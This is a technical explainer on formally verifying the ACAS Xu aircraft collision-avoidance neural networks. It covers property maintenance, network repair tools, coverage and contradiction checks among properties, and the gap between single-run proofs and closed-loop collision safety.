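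*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a way to reuse part of an earlier search. The verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of active and inactive units it has shown impossible. If a later query only narrows an earlier one, those combinations remain impossible, so the verifier can skip them. A SAT solver, a program for problems in true-or-false logic, checks each new case against the record. The method works with any verifier that searches by splitting cases, and it made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

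This would suit an engineer who has checked property 9 for distances of 2,000 to 7,000 feet and then wants to recheck part of that range in more detail. It would help less when moving from one property to another. Properties 3 and 4 concern different headings, so neither region contains the other. Even within property 5, none of the four queries is a narrower version of another, because each has its own condition on the scores. A conflict that depends on the COC score may not hold in the query about weak left.

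Swisa and Katz reuse experience from earlier queries instead of facts. They trained a program by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to choose which unit the verifier should split next. The program first learns to imitate existing rules and then to improve on them, with a penalty for choices that lead to long searches. Checking properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks gives 180 queries. Swisa and Katz trained the program on about 5 percent of these and compared it on 170 with three fixed rules in the verifier Marabou, allowing each query one hour on a single processor.

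| Splitting rule | Queries solved | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 147 | 693 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 107 | 1,347 |

The averages count each timeout as an hour. The learned rule saved about 3.7 hours over the 170 queries compared with Polarity, the fastest fixed rule, but training it took about two hours, so the gain is modest for so few properties. It would grow if engineers kept running new queries on the same networks. In a larger test of almost 3,000 robustness queries on N(1,1), the learned rule cut the average time by 6 percent compared with Polarity, saving about 17 hours.

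A poor choice of splits can slow a proof down but can't make it wrong, because the verifier still has to settle every case. Engineers can therefore try a learned rule for choosing splits on a retrained network without risking a false proof. Recorded conflicts can't be carried over in the same way because they depend on the network's exact weights. A combination of unit states that was impossible before retraining may become possible, so the verifier has to discard the record and start again.

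## Adding, correcting and retiring properties

A verifier proves one property of one network with fixed weights. The proof doesn't depend on any other property, so engineers can add an eleventh property without redoing the first ten proofs. Retraining a network changes its weights, so engineers must redo every proof about that network, even if they only wanted to fix one property.

Editing a property does not always invalidate earlier results. A proof remains valid after any edit that makes the property less demanding. For example, if no input in a region violates the property, none in a smaller part of that region does either. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* proves the general form of this rule. A counterexample remains valid after any edit that makes the property more demanding.

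| Change | Earlier proofs | Earlier counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove another property | still valid | still valid |
| Shrink the precondition or relax the postcondition | still valid | run each one again |
| Enlarge the precondition or tighten the postcondition | valid for the old demand; prove the added part | still valid |
| Add a network to the scope | still valid; the new network needs its own proof | still valid |
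| Change a network's weights | all in question for that network | run each one again |

Property 3 leaves out intruders whose heading is just above −π. To include them, an engineer could keep the 42 existing proofs and run 42 new queries on the missing range. Retraining N(2,9) would require rechecking five properties, which takes seven queries, but the results for the other 44 networks would still hold.

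### Property 2: a failure the researchers accepted

Property 2 forbids COC from being the worst choice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues reported violations on 35 of the 36 networks in scope, but at least one of these violations was false. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced a faster verifier, ReluVal, and attributed the counterexamples on N(4,2) and N(5,3) to rounding errors. The 2026 competition results support this explanation for N(4,2) but include a violation on N(5,3).

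Katz and colleagues report that the violations were acceptable behaviour. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. On this view, the fault was in the property, which did not account for the previous advisory.

A preference for repeating the previous advisory doesn't fully explain why property 2 fails. After a weak left, this preference would give weak left the best score. But property 2 fails only if COC scores worse than all four turns, including strong right, which is in the opposite direction.

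A corrected property could require that either COC or the previous advisory has the lowest score. This is neither stronger nor weaker than property 2. A network that repeats weak left while scoring COC worst would satisfy the corrected property but violate property 2, and one that switches to strong right while scoring COC second would do the reverse. Earlier results would not carry over, so every network would need a new proof. Katz and colleagues don't report making such a correction.

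Nobody has retired property 2 either. Ladner and colleagues still include it in the competition, with the wider scope the original researchers later gave it. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, which only requires hard questions with definite answers. But a "violated" result in the benchmark may concern behaviour that the networks' developers accepted.

The wording of a property can also change between papers. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) states property 2 as Katz and colleagues did, that COC is never the worst action. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead states that COC is never the best action, which would require a turn when the intruder is distant and slow. The likely cause is the scoring convention, which gives the worst advisory the "maximal" score.

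### Property 8: a failure in the network

Unlike property 2, property 8 allows for the previous advisory, weak left. N(2,9) may either continue with it or advise COC, but Reluplex found an input where the network did neither.

Katz and colleagues found that the network's answer on that input disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy. The researchers concluded that the network was wrong and planned to retrain it. The public benchmark still uses the old network, and verifiers were still finding the violation in 2026.

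### Deciding which side is wrong

An engineer should run the network on the counterexample before blaming the network or the property. Doing so would have exposed the rounding error on N(4,2). The engineer should then check that the units and the scope are right, since the counterexample in the Vehicle tutorial came from a network that the property was not meant to cover.

If the counterexample is real, the engineer needs evidence that comes from neither the network nor the property. For property 8, that evidence came from the lookup table. For property 2, Katz and colleagues mention no comparison with the table. They cite a tendency of the networks instead. This helps explain why the networks advise a turn, but it doesn't show that the advice is correct. The tendency may well be deliberate, because the designers included the previous advisory to keep successive advisories consistent. Checking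 the table could have settled the matter, although the table may contain faults too.

The number of failures is weaker evidence than it looks. Failure on 35 networks suggests a common cause, but that cause could be the property or the training method, since the networks share both. The researchers checked property 8 on only one network, so it could not have failed on more.

It also helps to work out what a violation would do in flight. Every violation of property 2 means that the controller advises a turn in response to an intruder more than nine nautical miles away. Even if the aircraft flew straight at each other at the highest speeds allowed, they would take at least 44 seconds to meet. The turn may be needless and add to workload, but it is unlikely to cause a collision. Engineers could reasonably accept it if they record the reason and the corrected property, since without that record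 they could excuse any awkward counterexample as "acceptable behaviour".

### Properties 11 to 15

Wang and colleagues added five properties to the original ten:

| No. | Requirement | Scope | Relation to the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Intruder near, on the left: strong right scores better than COC | N(1,1) | follows from property 5 |
| 12 | Intruder distant and much slower: COC | N(3,3) | property 2's region, with a stronger demand |
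| 13 | Intruder at least 60,000 feet away, in any direction, both aircraft slow: COC | N(1,1) | overlaps property 6 |
| 14 | Intruder near, on the left: strong right | N(4,1), N(5,1) | property 5 on two more networks |
| 15 | Intruder near, on the right: strong left | N(4,1), N(5,1) | roughly a mirror image of property 14 |

ReluVal settled each added property in under 15 minutes, and the earlier results were unaffected. But some of the additions overlap with existing properties. Property 11 covers the same input region and network as property 5, which requires strong right to beat all four other advisories, so a proof of property 5 also proves property 11. Property 14 could have been added by extending the scope of property 5. Only property 13 covers a new kind of encounter on N(1,1). These additions do not establish whether the larger set is complete.

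Property 11's description also conflicts with its scope. The description refers to a comparably large vertical separation, but the property applies to N(1,1), the network for τ = 0.

Copying the old properties introduced another error. Wang and colleagues print property 9 with the intruder's direction between 0.7 and π radians, which is the range for property 10. The original range, −0.4 to −0.14, puts the intruder slightly to the right of the ownship's nose, while the printed range puts it to the left or behind. If they ran the property as printed, their result for property 9 applies to a different encounter. A specification that grows over several papers needs version numbers.

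### Properties mined from a network

Engineers can also extract properties from a network automatically, as Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) did for N(1,1) in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method looks for patterns of active and inactive units that always lead to the same advisory. For instance, in the toy network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the pattern "first unit active, second inactive" occurs exactly when x is positive, and y then equals x.

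The researchers ran 384,221 inputs with known labels through N(1,1) and recorded which units were active. For each layer, they trained a decision tree to predict the advisory from which units were active. Each path through the tree gives a candidate rule, such as "if these units are active and those are inactive, the advisory is COC". They discarded rules with exceptions in the data and used Reluplex to check others. When Reluplex found a counterexample, they added conditions to the rule and checked it again.

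The trees took four and a half minutes to train and produced 25 patterns. One fifth-layer pattern for COC matched 109,417 of the inputs. A pattern deep in the network can correspond to many separate input regions, so the researchers also extracted patterns that fix the units in the earlier layers. Each of these patterns describes a single region with flat sides. The researchers proved 3,600 of these properties, taking about a minute for each.

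To make the regions readable, they fitted boxes inside them. In one box, the intruder is 31,900 to 37,976 feet away, to the left and somewhat behind, with a fixed heading and speed, and the advisory is COC. Domain experts validated examples like this one as new properties of the network. Some of the boxes came from patterns that Reluplex could not prove in 12 hours, so expert approval does not mean that a property was proved.

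Another published example requires strong left for an intruder 499 feet away, but gives its direction as at least −0.314 and at most −3.14. The two limits were presumably swapped. No number meets both, so every network satisfies the property as written. The paper has an erratum that corrects the definitions of three other ACAS Xu properties.

Mined properties make poor requirements for the network they came from. They describe what the network does, so it can't violate them. If it wrongly advised COC over some region, mining would yield a provable property requiring COC there. An expert can turn such a description into a requirement, but only by checking that the behaviour is correct. Reviewers in the experiments by Siu and colleagues tended to approve specifications they should have rejected, and few people would read 3,600 boxes carefully.

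A mined property is more useful for checking the next version of the network. Once an expert has approved the property, a retrained network that fails it has changed in a way nobody asked for. *Prophecy* (2025), which describes a tool based on this method, presents mined rules as a link to high-level requirements. It also describes NNrepair, which repairs a network using mined rules as the standard of correct behaviour. This approach is sound only to the extent that the network's existing behaviour is right.

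### Repairing a network: SpecRepair

The usual response to a failure like property 8 is to retrain the network and verify it again, perhaps many times. SpecRepair, the tool by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, automates this loop:

1. **Measure the violation.** The tool turns the property into a number that is negative when an input breaks it. For property 2, this is the highest score among the four turns minus the COC score. If COC scores 20 and the highest turn scores 15, the result is −5.
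2. **Search for counterexamples.** An optimizer looks for the input with the lowest value. It doesn't stop at the first negative one, because the researchers found that severe violations led to more successful repairs.
3. **Retrain with a penalty.** Training continues from the current weights. The quantity it tries to minimize is the usual training error plus a penalty for each counterexample, equal to the size of the violation times a weight that starts at 1.
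4. **Increase the penalty.** If a counterexample still breaks the property after training, its weight doubles and training resumes. A violation of 5 then costs 10, and later 20.
5. **Search again.** The new network may have new counterexamples, which go back to step 3.
6. **Verify.** When the search finds nothing, a verifier tries to prove the property. A counterexample at this stage also goes back to step 3.

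The search is fast but can miss violations, so only the final verification provides a guarantee. The verifier usually has to run only once.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested SpecRepair on 36 ACAS Xu cases, with a three-hour limit for each. Of the 33 cases that concerned property 2, SpecRepair repaired 28, timed out on four and got no verdict from the verifier on one. It also got no verdict for property 7 on N(1,9) and timed out on property 8. So every successful repair removed behaviour that Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable, while the fault they had wanted to fix remained. A repair tool doesn't check whether the property is correct, so the diagnosis has to come first.

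In the median case, a repaired network gave the same advisory as the original on 99.5 percent of sampled inputs. The researchers had no access to the original training data, so they compared each network with its unrepaired version and called the agreement accuracy. The repairs therefore changed little, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the changes brought the networks closer to the lookup table.

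Another tool in the comparison, nRepair, repaired 29 cases and took a median of 10 seconds, against almost ten minutes for SpecRepair. But it kept only 87.6 percent of the advisories. In the median case, it changed the scores by an average of 1,996, compared with 0.1 for SpecRepair. Changes in scores can matter even where the advisory stays the same, because property 1 sets an upper limit on the COC score.

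Repairing a network for property 2 alone proves only that property. Properties 1, 3 and 4 also apply to each of the 28 repaired networks, so 84 earlier results need checking again. SpecRepair can take several properties at once and penalize violations of all of them. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tried this on N(2,9) with all five of its properties, but the tool timed out. It had also timed out on property 8 alone, so this result doesn't show how much harder the other four properties made the task.

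### Smaller and more local repairs

One way to protect the other properties is to change as little as possible. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) argues that a patch must be small enough for the rest of the safety case to survive. It defines repair as follows:

is there a way to change at most k parameters so that, for every input in A, the output lies in B?

Repairing a network is harder than verifying it because repair requires finding parameters that work for every input, whereas a verifier looks for a single bad input. The limit k helps but doesn't guarantee that other properties will still hold, since changing one weight can alter the output for almost every input. To protect those properties, each would have to be included in the repair problem alongside the first. The paper also points out that repair tools search over continuous weights and then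 round the result, which changes the mathematical problem. The final proof should therefore cover the rounded weights that the aircraft will use.

A patch that acts only in part of the input space protects existing proofs more firmly. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs a controller using failed analyses of how the controller and its surroundings behave over time. For one class of controllers, the repair is a small circuit added to the original controller. If the circuit leaves the output unchanged outside a known region, every proof about a single run outside that region still holds. ReachECO is guaranteed to stop, but an unsafe controller may need many patches, and the analysis requires a lot of computation over long periods.

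Safety Nets, the small correction tables studied by Christensen and colleagues, suit a failure like the one on property 8 for the same reason. The engineers could leave N(2,9) alone and store the original table's advice wherever the network disagrees with it. In an earlier ACAS Xu study that Christensen and colleagues describe, the corrections took up only 162 kilobytes for one set of networks and 39 for another, but those networks, at 122 and 218 megabytes, were much larger than the 45 prototypes.

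New requirements can also arise after a controller is in use. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) considers obstacles that appear one after another. The proof of safety is a barrier certificate, a function whose values show that the system can't get from its starting states to an unsafe one. Each new obstacle adds unsafe states that the old certificate doesn't cover, so the method repairs the certificate locally and starts from the repaired version when the next obstacle appears. Local repair was 17.3 times faster on average than retraining everything, in the cases where retraining succeeded. Retraining timed out from the second obstacle onwards on three of the four test systems, and it failed at the first obstacle on the fourth.

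### Reusing proofs after a network changes

After retraining an ACAS Xu network, the simplest option is to prove everything again. Even if each check took the 2026 competition's limit of 116 seconds, the 84 checks left over from SpecRepair would take less than three hours. Reusing earlier proofs is more valuable for larger networks, or for engineers who retrain often.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes methods for using an old proof to guide a new one when two networks have the same structure and similar weights. The verifier keeps the tree of case splits from the first proof and uses it to decide which splits the second proof needs. It still has to check every case at the ends of the branches against the new weights.

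*MUC-G4* reuses smaller combinations of unit states from the original search. When a branch of that search ends in a contradiction, the method removes any unit states that aren't needed to produce the contradiction. For example, if units 1, 2 and 3 can't all be inactive, unit 1 being inactive may be enough to cause the contradiction. The verifier then tests this shorter combination on the changed network. If it is still impossible, the verifier can skip every branch that contains it.

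The method is for compressed networks, in which engineers have rounded the weights or removed units. Rounding leaves every unit in place, but removing units can make some old cases meaningless, so replaying the old search in its original order may not work. Testing the short combinations one by one doesn't rely on that order.

Proofs can also help when properties are added for an unchanged network. Gopinath and colleagues used their fifth-layer pattern as a lemma. To prove that N(1,1) advises COC throughout property 10's region, they proved that every input in the region produces a strengthened version of the pattern, and that this pattern always leads to COC. The two steps took seven minutes, compared with 31 for a direct proof. The second step can be reused for any other property that requires COC, if its region produces the same pattern. For property 6's region, the original pattern covered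 only 5,276 of the 7,618 relevant training inputs, so they had to split the proof.

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method on image classifiers in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*. The verifier proves that a box of values at a middle layer is safe, then stores the box. Any later query whose values at that layer fit inside the box needs no further work. But a box wide enough for many queries must allow for every unit that is undecided in any of them, which often makes it too loose to prove safe. The researchers' improved method was only 1.13 times as fast on average as earlier reuse, and they expect no gain for some networks.

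Their cost model also suggests that this kind of reuse would do little for ACAS Xu. The work of building a box has to be spread over the queries that might use it, and earlier successes involved a few hundred queries per input. On N(1,1), properties 6 and 13 are the only numbered ones that require COC to have the lowest score, and together they cover three input regions. If building one box took as much work as one full proof, it would take a third of the total work before saving any.

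## Checking the set for gaps, overlaps and contradictions

A set of properties can leave most inputs without any requirement, even if every property holds. Two properties can also require incompatible outputs for the same input. Checking the properties one at a time reveals neither problem. Most checks on the whole set don't involve a network, so engineers can run them before training one.

### How much of the input range the properties cover

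One test for gaps is to compute how much of the operating range each precondition covers. The limits of property 7, as Katz and colleagues define it, give the full range. A precondition that limits each quantity separately describes a box in five dimensions. Its share of the volume is the product of its shares of the five ranges. For property 3:

| Quantity | Width in property 3 | Full width | Share |
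|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 300 feet | 60,760 feet | 0.00494 |
| Direction of intruder | 0.12 radians | 6.283 radians | 0.0191 |
| Heading of intruder | 0.0416 radians | 6.283 radians | 0.00662 |
| Speed of ownship | 220 feet per second | 1,100 feet per second | 0.2 |
| Speed of intruder | 240 feet per second | 1,200 feet per second | 0.2 |

The product is about 2.5 parts in 100 million.

A network's coverage is the sum of its properties' shares, minus any overlap. The five properties that apply to N(1,1) together cover about 0.07 percent of the range. Property 6 covers 0.05 percent and property 1 covers 0.02 percent, while properties 3 and 5 add almost nothing. Property 4 adds zero because it fixes the intruder's heading at 0, which leaves its box with no width in that direction and so no volume.

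Even this figure overstates the coverage, because properties 1 and 2 limit the COC score without ruling out any of the five advisories. The last column of the next table uses the original scopes and counts only the regions where a property forbids at least one advisory.

| Network | Properties | Covered by any property | Some advisory forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0.07% | 0.05% |
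| N(1,7), N(1,8) | 1 | 0.02% | none |
| N(1,9) | 1, 7 | 100% | 100% |
| N(2,9) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| N(3,3) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 0.02% | 5.6 in 100 million |
| N(4,5) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| the other 38 | 1, 3, 4, and usually 2 | 0.02% | 2.5 in 100 million |

The properties allow any advisory in any situation on N(1,7) and N(1,8). On 38 other networks, they forbid an advisory only in the tiny input regions that properties 3 and 4 cover.

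The mean coverage over the 45 networks, 2.2 percent, is misleading because nearly all of it comes from property 7, which N(1,9) violates. Without properties 7 and 8, each of which was checked on only one network and failed, the mean falls to 0.02 percent.

### Volume, frequency and danger

Volume depends on how one measures the inputs. The calculation above weights every foot of distance equally, but a ring of fixed width around the ownship covers more area the farther out it lies. Weighting by area instead would reduce property 3's share to about 1.4 parts in a billion and nearly double property 1's.

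A property can also have a large volume but describe encounters that few operators will ever see. Property 1 accounts for almost all the coverage on most networks, but it requires an ownship flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound at sea level, and an intruder moving at no more than about 40 miles per hour. Property 4 requires a heading of exactly 0, which noisy sensors will almost never report, so it covers almost none of the overtaking encounters it describes. Allowing headings within 0.01 radians of 0 would give it some volume, but only about 5 parts in a billion.

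The volume a property covers also doesn't show how dangerous a violation would be. Property 6 covers almost 90,000 times as much of the range as property 5, but violating it means a needless turn for an intruder more than two miles away. Violating property 5 could mean turning the wrong way with an intruder 250 to 400 feet away, so a safety engineer might reasonably care more about gaps around it.

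A better way to measure frequency would be to replay simulated encounters and count how many advisories fall under at least one property. One could then weight the advisories by collision risk. The result would depend on how realistic the encounters were, but supersonic encounters would at least contribute little to it.

### Published measures of coverage

Gopinath and colleagues measure a property's coverage by its support, the number of known inputs that match it, rather than by volume. Their fifth-layer pattern for COC on N(1,1) matched 28 percent of the labelled inputs, while the 3,600 properties they proved about separate regions corresponded to only 5,532 inputs, or 1.4 percent. Grouping many regions under one pattern covers far more data, but the result is harder to review.

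Support depends on the choice of data. Property 6's region contains 7,618 of the labelled inputs, about 2 percent, which is 40 times the region's share of the volume. This is probably because the data include many inputs with a heading of exactly −π, as a grid of table entries would, and property 6 covers a thin slice beside that value.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, measure coverage as a share of the region where one advisory applies. For head-on encounters with a previous advisory of COC and τ = 0, they test how much of the weak left region they can cover with specifications that guarantee weak left. They start with the usual method in neural network verification, which draws a box around a known input and stops before the nearest input with a different advisory.

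Their alternative is a neural activation pattern, which fixes the states of some hidden units and leaves the rest free, as the patterns mined by Gopinath and colleagues do. To learn a pattern, they run many weak left inputs through the network and fix each unit that is in the same state for nearly all of them. They then free the units one at a time, which can only enlarge the region. If a verifier can still prove that every matching input gets the right advisory, the unit stays free; otherwise they fix it again.

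| Specification | Share of the weak left region |
|---|---|
| Boxes around three inputs | 4.23% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three inputs | 7.64% |
| One pattern learned from all three | 10.61% |
| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.36% |
| The same pattern with unneeded units freed | 32.43% |

The best pattern covers almost eight times as much of the region as the boxes do, but still leaves out two thirds of it. These percentages can't be compared with the 0.07 percent for N(1,1), because they measure how much of one advisory's region is covered in one kind of encounter.

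Geng and colleagues argue that writing such a specification by hand is impractical because the weak left region has an irregular shape. They describe a circular problem: people use machine learning because they can't write down a precise definition, but verification requires one. The problem is less severe for ACAS Xu because the lookup table already gives an advisory for each of its entries. Like other mined properties, a learned pattern doesn't show that the advice is right.

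### When properties 3 and 7 meet

Two properties can interact only if they apply to the same network and some input satisfies both preconditions. This is easy to check when the preconditions are boxes, because their ranges must overlap in all five input quantities. Properties 3 and 5 both apply to N(1,1), but no input satisfies both preconditions, because property 3 covers distances of at least 1,500 feet and property 5 covers distances of at most 400 feet.

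Under the original scopes, property 1 overlaps with property 2 on 36 networks, with property 6 on N(1,1) and with property 7 on N(1,9). The combined requirements are unsurprising. Where properties 1 and 6 overlap, for example, COC must have the lowest score, and that score must be at most 1,500.

The wider scope that VNN-COMP uses for property 3 includes N(1,9), where property 7 covers every input.

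For an intruder close ahead and flying towards the ownship, property 3 forbids COC and property 7 forbids both strong turns, so together they require weak left or weak right. Someone who reviewed the two properties separately could approve both without noticing this. Properties 4 and 7 have the same combined effect when the ownship is overtaking a slower intruder.

The combined demand is consistent but hard to justify. The aircraft in property 3 pass each other in less than a second, and N(1,9) is for aircraft that will stay vertically separated for another 100 seconds, so COC seems reasonable. *NNV* (2020), a paper on the verifier of that name, reports that N(1,9) does advise COC somewhere in this region. Retraining N(1,9) to satisfy both properties would make it advise pointless turns.

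### Finding a contradiction without a network

Some pairs of properties leave no advisory at all. Suppose a specialist in operator workload and a specialist in collision risk each write a property for N(1,1):

- Property A: if the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, COC has the lowest score.
- Property B: if the intruder is at most 15,000 feet away and within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, COC does not have the lowest score.

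Each is plausible alone. A solver can find the conflict with two questions, neither of which involves the network's weights.

The first question is whether any input satisfies both preconditions:

ρ ≥ 12,000 and ρ ≤ 15,000 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

The answer is SAT. An intruder 13,000 feet dead ahead is one example.

The second question is whether any five scores satisfy both postconditions. The solver treats the scores as unknown numbers that can take any value. Property A requires COC to score lower than each of the other four advisories, while property B requires at least one of the four to score no higher than COC. That gives four cases, and the case for weak left is:

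COC < WL and WL ≤ COC

Together these imply COC < COC, which is impossible. The other three cases fail in the same way, so the answer is UNSAT. Here, UNSAT means that no network could satisfy both properties.

Without this check, the conflict between properties A and B would look like a training problem. Every version of the network would violate at least one of them, and a repair tool such as SpecRepair would keep retraining until it ran out of time. The specialists have to resolve the conflict themselves, perhaps by excluding intruders dead ahead from property A.

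Checking postconditions in pairs can miss a contradiction among three or more. Suppose three properties cover the same region, and one forbids COC, another forbids weak turns and the third forbids strong turns. Any two of them allow at least one advisory, but all three together allow none. The check therefore has to cover every group of properties that share an input. These groups are easy to find when the input regions are boxes, because if every two boxes in a group overlap, some input lies in all of them.

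Tied scores can hide a contradiction of this kind. If "lowest" means strictly lower than every other score, five equal scores satisfy all three prohibitions, since no advisory is strictly lowest. The solver would return SAT even though the system still has to issue one of the five. For this check, the postconditions should count an advisory tied for lowest as one the system might issue.

The two questions can be asked separately because the ACAS Xu postconditions don't mention the inputs. In the car example, the permitted output depended on the car's position, so the solver would have to look for a position at which every output is unacceptable. This "there is … for every …" question is harder to solve than an ordinary query.

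Geng and colleagues require a similar check for activation patterns. Patterns for different advisories must not share any input, because an input that matched both would need two advisories. This rule would be too strict for the ACAS Xu properties, which can overlap safely if their postconditions are compatible.

If one network is proved to satisfy every property in a set, those properties can't contradict each other. N(1,1) satisfies all five of its original properties, so those five are compatible. A separate check for contradictions is most useful before training or after a proof fails.

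### Vacuous and redundant properties

A property is vacuous if no input satisfies its precondition. A verifier then finds no counterexample and reports the property as proved, whatever the network does. Under the scoring rules described in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022), a tool would earn the same ten points for this result as for proving a non-vacuous property.

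The mined property with its limits swapped is vacuous in this sense, and running the query without its output constraints would reveal this. The test also needs to include the range limits, because otherwise it misses preconditions that can be met only outside the operating range, such as a distance of at least 61,000 feet. A small part of Property 6 is vacuous in this way, since its distances extend 1,240 feet beyond the range.

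Other preconditions may be possible but never arise in flight. Property 2 applies when the previous advisory was to turn and the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away. The system would have issued that advisory about a second earlier, when the intruder was at most about 1,260 feet nearer. If the system never advised turns at such distances, the situation could not arise unless the turn was advised because of another aircraft. Whether it arises depends on a sequence of advisories, so checking the preconditions can't determine this.

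A postcondition can also be trivially true. The solver can check for this by searching for five scores that violate it. If none exist, the property can't fail.

A property is redundant if it follows from another, as property 11 does from property 5. To confirm this, the solver searches for an input in property 11's region that lies outside property 5's, and then for scores that satisfy property 5's postcondition but violate property 11's. Both searches return UNSAT.

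Properties 1 and 2 share an input region, but neither is redundant. If COC scores 1,400 and every turn scores 1,000, property 1 holds and property 2 fails. The reverse is true if COC scores 2,000 and one turn scores 2,100.

A redundant property doesn't change what the set requires, and it can help readers. If the wider scope of property 3 were intentional, adding "only weak turns in this region" for N(1,9) would be redundant but would state the combined requirement explicitly. The drawback is having another property to keep up to date.

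### Specifications for the whole input range

More properties could fill the gaps, but it would take millions of them if each covered a box as small as property 3's. An alternative is a global specification, which restricts the network's output for every input. Property 7 does this for one network. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark called cersyve in which every property covers the whole range of states. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each network includes a model of how the system moves. They contrast it with ACAS Xu, whose properties mostly cover parts of the range.

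In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) study hyperproperties, which are requirements that compare several runs of one network. In ACAS Xu, for example, headings of π and −π are the same direction, so the network should give the same scores for both.

To check a hyperproperty with an ordinary verifier, Boetius and Leue build one larger network. A small network at the front generates the pairs of inputs to compare, two copies of the controller process them, and a small network at the end computes a number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the hyperproperty. The verifier must prove that this number is never negative.

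A global property can easily be too strong. For example, requiring any two nearby inputs to get the same advisory would force the network to give the same advisory everywhere, because a chain of small steps connects any two inputs in the range. Boetius and Leue therefore limit how much the scores may change, or let the network mark some inputs as unreliable.

The printed formula for monotonicity has a similar flaw. It is meant to require that a chosen output never increases when a chosen input does, but it lets all the other inputs change as well. Two inputs with the same distance but different directions would then need the same COC score, so the score could depend only on distance. The formula should hold the other inputs fixed.

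Even the corrected version can be wrong for ACAS Xu. Requiring that COC never score worse as the intruder gets farther away would be a mistake, because a more distant intruder can be more dangerous. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at a combined 900 feet per second, and τ, the time until they lose vertical separation, is 60 seconds. If they start 1,800 feet apart, they pass each other after two seconds, while still vertically separated. If they start 54,000 feet apart, they meet after 60 seconds, just as they lose that separation.

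Many global demands are also too weak to use alone. A network that gave the same five scores for every input would satisfy monotonicity and any limit on how fast the scores change. Cordeiro and colleagues put hyperproperties in a different category from domain-specific properties like those of ACAS Xu, and the two kinds can work together. Suppose no score changes by more than K times the largest change in any scaled input. If some turn scores at least m below COC at an input, COC can't become the lowest score within a distance of

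m / (2K)

because the two scores can approach each other by at most 2K per unit of distance. With m = 10 and K = 100, the distance is 0.05, or 18 degrees of heading. A proof of property 4 with that margin would then cover a broad band of headings instead of only 0.

Proving the limit K is the hard part, since Katz and colleagues could check a comparable demand only on small networks. Boetius and Leue cite later successes with global robustness and fairness as evidence that such proofs are feasible, but they note that their general method doesn't replace techniques specialized for one kind of demand.

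## From verified properties to collision avoidance

Each proof covers a single run of one network, but an encounter between two aircraft involves a long sequence of runs. Even proofs of properties that together cover every input would therefore not be enough to show that the aircraft stay apart.

### From one run to a whole encounter

An open-loop property takes the network's inputs as given, but in flight those inputs depend on earlier advisories. Each advisory affects how the ownship moves, which changes the next inputs, and it partly determines which network is used next.

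A closed-loop property covers this whole cycle as it repeats throughout the encounter. In one 75-second encounter that Bak and Tran recorded, ten of the 45 networks produced at least one advisory.

A controller may satisfy an open-loop property every second and still do very little to avoid a collision. Property 3 forbids COC when an intruder is close ahead and flying towards the ownship, but it doesn't specify which way to turn. A system that alternated between weak left and weak right would satisfy the property but fly almost straight ahead.

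The usual way to get from single runs to a whole encounter is induction. It needs an invariant, which is a set of situations that the system never leaves. The proof then has four parts:

1. Every encounter starts inside the invariant.
2. No situation inside the invariant is a collision.
3. In every situation inside it, the network issues an advisory that is allowed there.
4. Following any allowed advisory until the next one keeps the aircraft inside it, without a collision on the way.

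Only part 3 concerns the network. It is an open-loop requirement that engineers can split into as many properties as they like. The ten ACAS Xu properties resemble pieces of part 3, but the other parts are missing. Katz and colleagues did not choose the postconditions to make part 4 true, and in most situations the properties allow every advisory. Research on verifiers still concentrates on such open-loop questions, including those in the ACAS Xu benchmark of the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

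### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions in every encounter, under assumptions that favour the system. The intruder flies in a straight line at a constant speed. The ownship also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. Real encounters are harder, so a system should at least be safe under these conditions.

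An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range. Either the aircraft fly at the same altitude throughout, so τ is always zero, or τ counts down by one each second. Bak and Tran check the distance once a second, and the encounter ends in a collision if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally when τ is zero. This is the horizontal limit for a near mid-air collision, so the aircraft don't have to touch.

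Searching forwards from every possible start would waste most of the effort on harmless encounters. Their method starts from the collisions instead:

1. **Round the situation.** Before a network runs, the software rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid, so a finite number of runs can take the place of a verifier.
2. **Divide up the collisions.** With steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, there are 4 position cells, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds and 240 headings. Five possible last advisories and two kinds of vertical motion bring the total to 1,267,200 cases.
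3. **Go back one second.** For each case, the method computes exactly where the aircraft could have been a second earlier.
4. **Check the advice.** It runs the networks that could have been active then and keeps only the situations in which they would have issued the advisory that leads to the collision.
5. **Repeat.** If no earlier situations remain, the case is safe. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, the method has found a complete path from a valid start to a collision.
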